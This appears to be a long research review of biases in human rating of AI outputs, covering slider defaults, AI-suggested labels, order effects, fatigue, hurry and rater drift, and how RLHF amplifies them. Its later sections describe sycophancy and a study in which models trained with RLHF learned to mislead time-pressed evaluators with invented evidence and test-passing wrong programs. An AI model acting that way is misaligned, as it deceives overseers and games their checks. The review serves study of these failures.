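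A default value pulls scores toward itself because a rater who changes nothing submits that value. If a 100-point slider starts at 50 and raters leave it there for 20% of responses, a model that deserves an average of 80 would get 74, and one that deserves 60 would get 58. The 20-point lead would shrink to 16. If the slider started at 100, the averages would be 84 and 68. The lead would still be 16, but scores from the two sliders would not be comparable. Starting the slider at a random point would avoid a consistent pull toward one value but would add noise.

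If raters cannot call a tie, as NVIDIA's could not, something minor may decide their choice when they see no real difference between two responses. Suppose 30% of pairs are true ties, raters break 70% of them in favour of the longer response, and length makes no difference on the other pairs. The longer response then wins 56% of the time, and random placement would not change this. If raters could call ties, and each tie counted as half a win, the longer response would win 50% of the time.

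Offering a tie gives raters an easy way to avoid a hard decision. Instructions can discourage this, but they also change what a tie means. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of AI answers in several languages, told raters to choose "Both are equal" only if necessary, for example when they couldn't analyse the answers or both were garbage. If both answers were good, they had to pick the better one. A tie in that dataset therefore often means that both answers were bad, while a tie in Bansal and colleagues' data can mean that both were excellent. Bansal and colleagues also dropped ties before training their reward model on comparisons, so that model's training data had no examples of responses that raters considered equally good.

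### Suggested labels

Some rating forms already contain a suggested answer for the rater to check. This saves effort if the suggestion is right. If it is wrong, raters may accept it because checking takes work or because it sounds plausible. Since everyone who labels the item sees the same suggestion, they may make the same mistake. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research by Fort and Sagot in which errors were more systematic when people corrected suggestions than when they labelled from scratch.

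Beck and colleagues tested how well people catch wrong suggestions. They showed 2,784 American crowdworkers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a value that an AI had supposedly extracted, and raters had to accept it or mark it as incorrect. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The first three suggestions were all correct for half the raters and all wrong for the other half. The results came from the remaining seven, which were the same for everyone and included four wrong ones.

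The raters missed 18% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 23% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table. They missed 69% of errors that they could catch only by applying the rules about which figures count. This is a concern for ratings of AI outputs, where the most serious mistakes are often conceptual. But the experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of these errors the raters would have made anyway.

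In a study by Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026), half the raters had to type in the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. In the abstract of the *Harvard Data Science Review* version, the researchers emphasise that these raters made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. But these raters also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, compared with 66% for the other group). The extra typing made raters more likely to accept suggestions, whether right or wrong, which the accuracy figures alone would not show.

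Among the roughly 1,200 raters who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate than raters with a favourable view of AI, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The study did not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference. The design also favoured sceptics, because more than half of the suggestions that counted were wrong. With a system that is usually right, their unnecessary corrections could outweigh the errors they catch. Still, a workforce of mostly AI enthusiasts could share a tendency to approve AI outputs, even on questions with a right answer.

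Neither a bonus for the most accurate 10% of raters nor the quality of the first three suggestions made a clear difference.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, did include a group that saw no AI suggestions, and used a task with more room for interpretation. They recruited 410 crowdworkers, most of whom labelled quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. For each quote, raters chose from 20 themes, such as mistrust or advice from family and friends. Five people labelled each quote, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Raters in the other groups saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, as a list with a note that they came from AI, or as highlighted answers in the form.

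Without suggestions, the majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked, compared with 81–87% with suggestions. The share that all five raters chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the answers were already highlighted on the form. Raters were no faster with suggestions and failed about as many attention checks, so they do not seem to have simply clicked through. They also felt more confident in their work.

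Majority voting amplifies a shared influence of this kind. If each of five raters has a 45% chance of choosing a certain theme, at least three of them will choose it 41% of the time. If a suggestion raises each rater's chance to 70%, the majority will choose it 84% of the time. A 25-point change in individual labels becomes a 43-point change in the final label. Real quotes vary in difficulty, so this example only illustrates the mechanism, but the experiment's results are of a similar size.

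The suggestions changed what the data seemed to show about the community. Raters working alone applied the label "basing decisions on data" to four of 200 quotes, making it the rarest of the personal reasons for getting vaccinated. Raters who saw GPT-4's suggestions in a list applied it to 19. The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Its F1 score, which measures how well its labels match the human ones, was 0.47 against the labels of people who worked alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. Llama 3.1's score rose by about the same amount when raters saw Llama's suggestions instead.

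Some of the new labels may have been improvements, since people working alone could easily overlook one of the 20 themes and a suggestion would remind them of it. The experiment had no expert labels to check the new ones against. Schroeder and colleagues point out that researchers who take the higher agreement as a sign of quality are assuming that the model was right.

Neither experiment involved choosing between AI responses, but raters who do that sometimes get suggestions too. Seed1.5-VL's raters, for example, were guided by an automatic ranking. If a ranking system favours long responses and raters tend to follow it, their labels will also favour long responses and will seem to confirm that the system ranks well. Shuffling the responses would not prevent this if each one kept its suggested rank. To measure the effect, a developer would have to hide the ranking from a random group of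 raters and compare their choices with everyone else's.

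## Do hurry, fatigue and practice change how raters label?

The same rater can label differently in June than in March even if the screen hasn't changed. At least five processes can cause this, and they may look identical on a graph of average scores.

| Process | What it depends on | Pattern in the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Time since the last rest | Change builds up during a session and fades after a break |
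| Learning | Number of items rated so far | Large change at first, then very little |
| Shifting standard | Date, or the outputs seen recently | Scores for the same quality move, and rest doesn't reverse it |
| Pull of the preceding item | The rater's last label | Each label depends partly on the one before it |
| Departure of raters | Who is still working | The group's average changes although no rater has |

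We can add the first four to the measurement model from the first section:

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + F(h) + L(n) + S(d) + \lambda Y_{i,t-1} + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $h$ is the time since the rater last rested, $n$ is the number of items they have rated, $d$ is the date, and $Y_{i,t-1}$ is their previous label. The functions $F$, $L$ and $S$ give the effects of fatigue, learning and a shifting standard, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the preceding item influences the current label.

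These effects are hard to separate because $h$, $n$ and $d$ tend to rise together. Someone who labels 200 items in one sitting becomes more tired and more practised at the same time. A break helps to separate fatigue from practice because it resets $h$ but not $n$. Having raters start on different dates helps to separate learning from a shift in everyone's standard.

Departure has no separate term because it changes which raters' tendencies ($\rho_i$) are averaged. If many of the stricter raters leave, the average acceptance rate rises even though the remaining raters label exactly as before. Recruiting different kinds of people at two workplaces has the same effect.

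### The pull of the preceding item

Survey researchers have long known that an answer can depend on the question before it. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck and colleagues, 2024), cited by Eckman and colleagues, found that labels also depend on the order in which raters see items. A rater may judge an item as more like the previous one (assimilation) or less like it (contrast). After a run of bad answers, a mediocre one could therefore look either worse or better.

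In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) reanalysed existing labels from Mechanical Turk. They tested whether a rater's previous label helped to predict the next one, after accounting for the label the item deserved. They found that the next label was sometimes closer to the previous one than expected and sometimes further from it.

On two tasks with only two possible labels, raters tended to give the opposite label to their previous one. The first task was to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and the second was to judge which of two events happened first. Among raters who matched the experts at least 60% of the time, the coefficients for the previous label were −0.17 and −0.57. For items that would otherwise split evenly, this means that raters would switch labels about 52% of the time in the first task and 57% in the second.

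Contrast could explain this, but so could the gambler's fallacy. A rater who expects about half the answers to be "true" may feel that a "false" is due after several "true" answers in a row. Mathur and colleagues cite evidence of this fallacy among asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires.

On a third task, scoring the emotions in news headlines, the previous label had no clear effect among reliable raters. The fourth task is closer to rating AI outputs. Crowdworkers scored machine translations from Spanish to English on a 100-point slider, according to how well each conveyed the meaning of a reference translation. The translations came in sets of 100, and at least 15 people rated each set. A translation tended to score higher if the rater had scored the previous one highly.

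The effect was small for reliable raters, with a coefficient of 0.03, compared with 0.19 for raters whose work the researchers had rejected as poor. Among the reliable raters, it weakened with practice, from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last. Mathur and colleagues suggest that people need some time to settle on how to use the slider.

The figure of 0.03 probably understates the preceding translation's effect on the score. The researchers estimated each translation's quality by averaging the scores of raters who had all seen the translations in the same order. If the preceding translation raised everyone's score, it also raised this average, so controlling for the average would have removed part of the effect.

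A simpler comparison avoids this problem. Translations that followed a high-scoring one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a low-scoring one. When the scores of 15 raters were averaged, the gap was still 0.12 standard deviations, or 2.4 points if a rater's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. This comparison may instead overstate the effect of the previous translation, because it doesn't adjust for quality, and better translations may have followed good ones by chance.

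Averaging removed so little of the gap because everyone rated the translations in the same order, which biased their ratings in the same way. Mathur and colleagues and Eckman and colleagues both recommend giving each rater a separate random order. The order effect then becomes random error, which averaging can reduce.

The fixed order should not have changed which translation system came out best. The systems' outputs appeared in random order, so each system's translations followed good and bad ones about equally often. But the scores of individual translations were still biased, and Mathur and colleagues warn against using such scores to train automatic measures of quality. The warning should also apply to reward models, which are automatic measures of quality trained on labels for individual outputs.

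Comparisons of two responses are probably less vulnerable to assimilation, because a generous mood left over from the previous task benefits both responses. But the rater reads one response before the other, so the first could affect the rater's judgment of the second in the same way.

### Fatigue within a session

The image dataset CIFAR-10H is useful for studying fatigue because it records the order in which people gave their labels. Its 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 tiny photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck, with ten attention checks mixed in. Their average accuracy was 94.9%.

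*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) compared each person's accuracy on the first 100 photographs with their accuracy on the last 100. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points for 18 people (0.7% of participants), nine of whom had passed at least three-quarters of the attention checks. Harder photographs do not explain the falls, because other people stayed accurate on the same ones.

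Mou and colleagues were designing a system that decides when to hand a case to a human expert, and they wanted realistic examples of an expert whose accuracy changes. They chose three of the 18:

- Rater 454 was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then deteriorated sharply. This person passed only six of the ten attention checks.
- Rater 1004 dropped to about 15% accuracy around photographs 100 to 120, then recovered fully.
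- Rater 54 improved at first, stayed nearly perfect for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered.

The researchers picked these three raters because their patterns were clear, so they show what drift can look like but not how common it is. The second rater may have been interrupted. Only the third rater's pattern resembles the gradual tiring people usually mean by fatigue, and even this rater partly recovered before the end.

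The count of 18 is a better guide to how often accuracy declines, but it includes only large declines. If everyone had been 95% accurate throughout, chance alone would have produced a fall of more than 10 points in one or two people. If everyone had become two points less accurate, only about ten people would have fallen that far. Counting large individual declines can therefore miss a small decline that affects everyone. Comparing the average accuracy of all 2,571 people in the first and second halves could reveal it.

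The analysis of CIFAR-10H also measures accuracy without regard to which wrong category people chose. It is evidence that some raters make more errors late in a session, but it doesn't distinguish random clicking from a habit of choosing "cat". The task was short and easy compared with checking a long AI answer, so fatigue could be more common among people who rate AI outputs.

Radiologists do more demanding work over longer hours. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so false alarms rose from about 17% to 28% of healthy cases. If the radiologists also caught more cancers later in the morning, they had simply lowered their threshold for flagging a problem, but if they caught fewer, they had become worse at telling healthy cases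 from cancers. Fatigue is only one possible cause, because time of day doesn't measure how long a radiologist has gone without rest.

### Do breaks restore judgment?

If fatigue is the cause, labels should recover after a break. Mou and colleagues describe a pattern like this in a study by Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) of 117,402 radiology reports drafted by doctors in training. The researchers measured how much each draft overlapped with the final version after a senior doctor's review. The overlap generally declined during the working day but rose temporarily around midday, when doctors had lunch. This recovery weakened toward the end of the week.

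This fits both fatigue during the day and incomplete recovery during the week, but it could also be that difficult cases arrive at certain hours. The senior doctors get tired too, and a tired reviewer might leave more of a draft unchanged, making it look better than it was. Overlap also can't show whether errors lean in one direction, because adding a finding and removing one can reduce it equally. The study supports the claim that people work less consistently when tired, but not that fatigue makes them more severe or more lenient.

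Mou and colleagues used the shape of this weekly pattern to simulate a radiologist, then exaggerated the ups and downs to test their system under strong drift. Accuracy in some of the simulated curves ranges from 50% to 100%, so the curves are not estimates of how much real radiologists' accuracy changes.

Crowdworkers can usually stop whenever they like, which may protect their labels from fatigue, but they may still be tired when they return from a break. *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which people misjudged how much rest they needed after continuous work, returned before they had fully recovered, and performed worse after the break. Employees with a fixed shift and a quota have less control over when they rest.

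A convincing test would give a random subset of raters a break while the others continued, then have both groups rate the same outputs. If the raters who continued chose the longer or more reassuring response more often than the rested group, fatigue would have shifted the labels. If their choices were only less consistent, fatigue would have added noise. Letting raters decide when to take breaks would bias the comparison, because tired raters would take them more often.

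### Months on the same task

The main evidence against long-term decline comes from Hata and colleagues, who analysed about nine million pieces of work from Mechanical Turk. Workers described parts of a photograph, wrote questions and answers about photographs, or checked whether those questions and answers were right. The projects ran for three to nine months, and the busiest 1% of description writers each did the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

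Hata and colleagues had expected quality to fall. Instead, among people who completed at least 100 tasks, it barely changed.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

These are averages, and individuals typically changed by about three points, up or down. The researchers could predict a person's accuracy at the end of the question-writing project from that person's first five tasks with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points when guessing that everyone would be average.

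The third task is the closest to rating but has the weakest measure of accuracy. A label counted as correct if it matched the majority vote of three people. Raters who all shift in the same way can keep agreeing with each other, so this measure can miss the change.

Two checks partly address this objection. The researchers judged 1,000 items themselves and agreed with the workers' majority label on 98.2% of them. Six months later, they sent 15,000 items to new workers, and the new majority label matched the old one on 99.3%. The second check would have revealed a large change in workers' standards over those six months. It might have missed a change that comes with experience, because it used new workers rather than retesting the original ones after months of practice.

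The study also provides little evidence about tiredness at the end of a day, so stable quality over months is compatible with fatigue within a session. Hata and colleagues plotted each person's accuracy against the share of their total tasks they had completed. Someone who worked for an hour every evening and became careless in the last ten minutes would have a flat line, because the careless minutes would be spread evenly across the months.

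A change in taste was unlikely to affect the labels much, either. In the checking task, workers decided whether a question was relevant to a photograph and whether the answer was accurate. Over several months, a person could change their mind about what makes an answer helpful or a joke funny, but not about whether a photograph shows a dog.

People who wrote descriptions and questions did become consistently more repetitive. Hata and colleagues found that the share of two-word sequences that were unique across consecutive tasks fell from 82.4% to 78.4% for descriptions and from 60.7% to 54.0% for questions. About 7% of people writing descriptions and 2% of those writing questions settled into stock phrases that would fit almost any photograph. Their statements were still true, so the accuracy figures did not reflect the change. Raters of AI outputs could develop a similar routine, such as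 choosing whichever answer has headings, which might even make their labels more consistent.

### When raters leave instead of changing

Hata and colleagues then ran an experiment to find out why quality was so stable. They randomly assigned 1,134 workers to a strict or a lenient standard for accepting their work. The strict standard required 96% accuracy on recent attention checks and the lenient one 70%. Some workers could see their current score and the standard, while others learned only whether their work had been accepted.

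Workers did not seem to do only as much as they needed to get paid. Those who knew that 70% was enough averaged 93.6%, compared with 95.2% for those who could see that they needed 96%, and the difference between the strict and lenient standards was not statistically significant. This seems to conflict with the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues, in which people found fewer typos when payment was guaranteed. The difference between the tasks may explain this, because finding the last few typos takes effort, while almost anyone who looks at the screen can tell a woman in a white dress from a sailboat.

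The strict standard mainly affected who kept working. Of the 267 people who could see that they needed a score of 96%, 200 stopped working once their score fell below it. Almost everyone who could see a standard of 70% carried on after falling below it, and often brought their score back up.

This kind of selection removes people who make mistakes when it is based on attention checks with obvious answers, but it could remove people with unusual preferences when it is based on outputs without a right answer. Suppose a contractor drops anyone who agrees with the majority less than 70% of the time. If most raters prefer formal answers, those who prefer casual ones will be dropped more often, and the remaining labels will increasingly favour formality even though no individual has changed how they rate. Detecting this shift requires comparing the early labels of the people who left with those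 of the people who stayed.

Hata and colleagues conclude that employers can relax checks on workers who start well. That seems reasonable for most workers, but the CIFAR-10H data give some reason for caution, because nine people passed the attention checks and still lost more than 10 points of accuracy in a single session. A contractor who stopped checking reliable raters also couldn't tell if they all moved to a new standard together.

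### Shifting standards in examination marking

Examination boards have studied changes in markers' severity for decades, because a student's result shouldn't depend on whether someone marked the essay on the first day or the last. Like raters of AI outputs, these markers read text, apply written criteria and give scores that involve judgment.

*Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (Hoskens and Wilson, 2001) estimated each rater's severity in five successive periods as raters scored an essay from the Golden State Examination. The raters drifted toward the mean, with severe raters becoming more lenient and lenient ones more severe.

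The raters' team leaders were receiving information about drift and passing it on, which could have contributed to the convergence. Some of the convergence may also have been regression to the mean. When a rater looks unusually severe in one period, estimation error has probably exaggerated that severity, so the rater will tend to look less extreme in the next.

Convergence of this kind would raise agreement whether or not the group's standard had shifted. Two raters who start out with one 6 points above the right score and the other 6 points below could converge on the right score, on the severe rater's score or on the lenient rater's. Agreement would improve in all three cases, but the labels would become more accurate only in the first.

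Severity can also be confused with central tendency, the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Leckie and Baird (2011), in *Rater effects on essay scoring*, treated the two as separate effects. A rater who becomes more cautious gives lower scores to excellent work and higher scores to poor work. If most of the essays are good, the rater's average score falls and the rater appears more severe. This matters for AI outputs because most answers from strong models may belong near the top of the scale, where caution and severity both lower scores.

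Comparing raters' scores with a fixed reference helps to show whether the whole group has become harsher or more lenient, or whether raters have shifted relative to one another. *Changes in the severity of marking*, a report on England's 2008 writing tests for the end of Key Stage 3 (around age 14), compared markers' scores with marks agreed by an expert panel. The data came from ordinary quality checks rather than an experiment, so other things could have changed during the marking period along with the number of scripts marked.

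Over longer periods, the changes may be small and depend on what raters are marking. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring stayed fairly stable between administrations of a test, while scoring of short English answers became slightly more severe. Essay scoring became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others.

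Each kind of score shifted consistently in one direction, but the shifts had little effect on students' results. Measurement Inc. puts the combined effect at less than one point on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points. The company's business is scoring tests, so it has an interest in reporting stability, but shifts in opposite directions would cancel out when a student's result combines many scores.

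Developers who train on separate labels for accuracy, tone and completeness could not rely on this cancellation. If raters became more lenient about tone and more severe about accuracy, the average of the two scores might stay the same even though each had shifted. The results also do not establish that raters of AI outputs would be equally stable. Students' essays are likely to be of similar quality from year to year, whereas AI outputs can improve considerably within a few months. A rater who sees better answers every week may come to expect more, and would then give a good answer a lower score than they would have given it a month earlier.

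### Speed and hurry

People can work faster because they have learned the task or because they have too little time, and the average time per item falls in both cases. In the checking task Hata and colleagues studied, workers went from 4.5 seconds per item to under 3.4 seconds without becoming less accurate. This speedup seems to come from practice, since they had an hour for a set of items that took about three minutes. The result therefore doesn't show that raters stay accurate when their employer allows five minutes for a fact-check that takes ten.

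Faster work did not explain the fall in agreement in the Setswana study either, but those raters could also set their own pace. To measure the effect of hurry, researchers have to vary the time allowed. Comparing fast raters with slow ones is not enough, because fast raters may be more skilled, and all raters spend longer on difficult items.

Some indirect evidence suggests that forcing people to slow down helps. Hata and colleagues cite survey research in which controlling how quickly questions appeared on screen helped prevent people from answering with minimal effort. This suggests that some carelessness comes from people who could take longer but don't. The research doesn't show which answers they give when they rush.

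Hurry could shift ratings of AI outputs in different directions, depending on what raters look for. Suppose one response has 900 words and three factual errors, and another has 300 words and one error. At 240 words a minute, reading both takes five minutes. A rater with half that time might read the first 300 words of each. If the errors are evenly spread, the rater will find one in each response and see no difference in accuracy. Hurry would then favour the longer response, because the rater would miss its other two errors.

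But the longer response might contain six useful points and the shorter one two. A hurried rater who reads only the first 300 words would find two useful points in each, and would then favour the shorter response. Every rater who reads from the top and stops when time runs out would be prone to both mistakes. A panel of a hundred such raters would be no better than three at catching an error in the last paragraph, and a model trained on their labels could learn to make its errors where hurried raters miss them.

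An experiment could test whether hurry makes raters miss more errors throughout a response or mainly near the end of long ones, which would give long responses an advantage. Researchers would plant errors at known places in pairs of responses, randomly assign raters two, five or ten minutes to judge the same pairs, and compare where each group missed errors. They would also need to record unfinished tasks, because if a short limit made careful raters give up, their absence would also change the labels.

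## What does a model learn from labels that have shifted?

A reward model learns from prompts, responses and labels, which don't show whether a rater had two minutes or ten. If hurry makes many raters favour long answers, the model learns to reward length just as it would if they had preferred long answers after careful thought. When developers then train another model to get higher rewards, long answers can become far more common than the labels alone would suggest.

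### How a condition effect enters the reward

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response a reward $r$, and the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

A rater has a 50% chance of preferring response A when both responses have equal rewards, and a 73% chance when A's reward is higher by 1. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) express the same relationship in log-odds in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. If $p$ is the probability that a rater prefers A, then $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ equals A's reward minus the other response's reward. Log-odds are convenient because separate influences on a choice add up.

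Suppose each response has a quality $q$ and a length $\ell$, and hurried raters give extra credit $c$ for each unit of length. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (q_A - q_B) + c(\ell_A - \ell_B) = (q_A + c\,\ell_A) - (q_B + c\,\ell_B)$$

The right-hand side is again a difference between two rewards, so a reward model can fit the hurried raters' labels perfectly by giving each response the reward $q + c\,\ell$. The developer would see no misfit, even when testing the reward model on other labels from the same raters.

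Suppose a longer answer is worse than a shorter one by 0.3 in log-odds, so raters with enough time prefer it 43% of the time. If hurried raters add 0.5 for its length, it leads by 0.2, and a single rater prefers it 55% of the time. The table shows how often the longer answer wins a majority vote if all the raters add the same 0.5 but otherwise judge independently.

| Number of raters | Longer answer wins, with hurry | Longer answer wins, without hurry |
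|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 43% |
| 3 | 57% | 39% |
| 101 | 84% | 7% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | Under 0.1% |

More raters make the right answer more certain when nobody hurries, and the wrong answer more certain when everybody does.

Often only some raters will be hurried. In this example, about 60% of the labels would have to come from hurried raters before the longer answer won overall. At 30%, the shorter answer still has the higher reward, but its lead has already halved from 0.30 to 0.15.

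A reward model can learn an effect of raters' working conditions only if that effect is correlated with something in the responses. For example, if raters tend to choose the left-hand response but the software shuffles the positions, their habit isn't correlated with any feature the model could learn to reward.

### How much label error can a reward model tolerate?

Labels flipped at random, like the choices of the coin-flipping raters in the section on pay, shrink differences in reward but don't reverse them unless more than half the labels are wrong.

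Shen and colleagues randomly flipped labels in four public preference datasets, using models with between 350 million and 7 billion parameters. They conclude that the reward models' performance holds up until 30–40% of labels are wrong, but with 30% flipped, accuracy had already fallen to between 79% and 95% of its peak, depending on the model and dataset. The reward models also became less confident, with predicted probabilities moving toward 50%.

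Accuracy is a poor guide to how much confidence a reward model loses when some of its training labels are wrong. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human comparisons, by flipping between 0% and 50% of the labels and training two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses halved at about 16% flipped labels in the smaller model and about 33% in the larger one.

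The starting labels also contained errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy, and Wu's 50 participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56% of the time. Both figures count legitimate differences of opinion as errors, so they don't measure how many labels a careful rater would take back.

More data can compensate for random errors. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 simulated labels, and reward models still improved with more labels in roughly the predicted way, though the fit was looser. But in simulations from *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022), adding data seemed to make things worse when some labels were wrong, especially if the data also contained irrelevant features. The rewards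 learned from faulty labels were closer to the true ones in situations like those in the training data, but further from them in situations that arose once an agent began optimising.

Random errors can increase the influence of length on reward. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between reward and length was 0.16 with the original labels and 0.39 when half of them were flipped, which left no information about preferences in the labels. Careless raters can therefore produce a reward model that favours long answers, even if they have no such preference themselves. An auditor who finds a strong preference for length in a reward model can't conclude that the raters shared it.

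The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu flipped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the largest reward gaps or the 30% with the smallest. Flipping the clear pairs did limited damage, but flipping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal. Flipping the close pairs changed which response the smaller model ranked higher in 40% of cases, compared with 44% when Wu flipped half of all labels at random. Human errors probably fall mainly on close pairs, since people in the three-day test from the first section changed their minds more often when they had called one response only slightly better. Experiments that flip labels at random may therefore make reward models look more robust than they are in practice.

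Some systematic shifts may be easier to correct. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". With earlier methods, developers had to set by hand how much more a strong preference counted than a slight one. The new method learns from the data where raters draw the lines between grades. If Scale AI's raters did learn to give stronger judgments than Translated's, as the NVIDIA researchers suspect, a method like this could in principle correct for the difference by learning separate lines for each contractor. It could not correct for hurried raters' tendency to reward length, because that changes which response they prefer as well as how strongly they prefer it.

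### How optimisation amplifies a small preference

When developers train a model against a reward model, they usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$, and let $\lambda$ be the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of training is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

With a weaker penalty, differences in reward have a larger effect on the trained model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either answer in the example above. With $\lambda = 1$, a model trained on hurried labels would give the longer answer 55% of the time, the same rate at which a single hurried rater prefers it. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it would give the longer answer 88% of the time, compared with 5% if it were trained on unhurried labels. A 12-percentage-point shift in raters' preferences would therefore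 become an 83-point shift in the model's behaviour at $\lambda = 0.1$.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the same reasoning to their hypothetical case in which strain raises the preference for comforting responses from 50% to 53%. That shift adds about 0.12 to the difference in reward. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it would raise the share of comforting responses from 50% to 77%.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged, generate $N$ answers to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. This method, called best-of-$N$, uses only the order of the rewards. In the two-answer example, best-of-4 selects the longer answer 94% of the time, whether its reward is higher by 0.2 or by 0.002. Real answers vary in many ways, so a tiny preference for length would usually have less effect.

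Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general condition for amplification. If $g(y)$ is 1 when an answer has some feature and 0 otherwise, the ideal training changes how common the feature is by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\text{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(g,\; e^{r/\lambda}\right)$$

where $Z$ is a positive constant. The feature becomes more common only if the starting model's answers that have it tend to have higher rewards, with the very highest rewards counting most. This explains why a condition effect on the labels may not be amplified:

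- The effect may be too small to outweigh quality. If hurried raters add only 0.2 for length, the longer answer still trails by 0.1, and training makes it less common. But with $\lambda = 0.1$ the model would still give it 27% of the time, instead of 5% without hurry.
- The effect may vary between raters. If half of them add 0.5 for length and the other half subtract 0.5, the longer answer wins 43% of the time, as it would without hurry.
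- The model may be unable to change the feature, as with position on the screen, or may almost never produce it. An answer that the starting model gives once in 1,000 attempts would still appear in under 1% of cases after its odds rose sevenfold.

Winning most comparisons also doesn't guarantee that a feature will become more common, because the reward depends on how strong the preferences are. Suppose a feature wins 55% of the time in nine kinds of comparison but only 5% of the time in a tenth, perhaps because it is offensive there. Its average log-odds are about −0.11, so weak optimisation would make it less common overall.

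Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-$N$ made agreement more common as $N$ grew, and on the others it made agreement less common. The experiment confirms that a reward model's preference predicts the direction in which behaviour changes. It involved no raters, so it doesn't establish that people's labels caused the preference for agreement, or the conditions under which people gave those labels.

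The best evidence that a slight imbalance in human labels can become a strong preference in the reward comes from studying answer length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used RLHF to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 19,600 human-labelled comparisons of long answers to questions. The labels favoured longer answers only slightly, but the correlation between reward and length was 0.72. After RLHF, the average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230. Comparing answers of similar length showed that only 2% of the increase in reward came from anything other than length.

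Balancing the training labels so that longer answers no longer won more often removed the correlation with length, but it also lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model had evidently learned little from the original labels besides a preference for longer answers. Length mattered less on technical questions where website users' votes served as labels. There, more than half of the increase in reward was unrelated to length.

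A preference for length need not be an error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want detail and sometimes ask for it, and *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) says that attributing people's preferences to length alone is an oversimplification. Singhal and colleagues did not compare raters who had more time with raters who had less, so the slight preference for length in their data could reflect hurry, a liking for thorough answers, or both.

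### Do models learn to mislead people who are short of time?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when people have little time to check a model's work. In one kind of task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct.

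The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, recruited through the freelance platform Upwork, and 10 students who could program in Python. The readers had three minutes per question and the programmers had ten minutes per program. Both groups earned more for correct judgments, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often the evaluators approved wrong outputs.

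| Task | Source of the reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Model of human judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Model of preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators' overall approval rate also rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were barely more accurate. The evaluators seem to have tried as hard as before, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs. After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. Their wrong programs were harder to read but more often passed the tests evaluators wrote.

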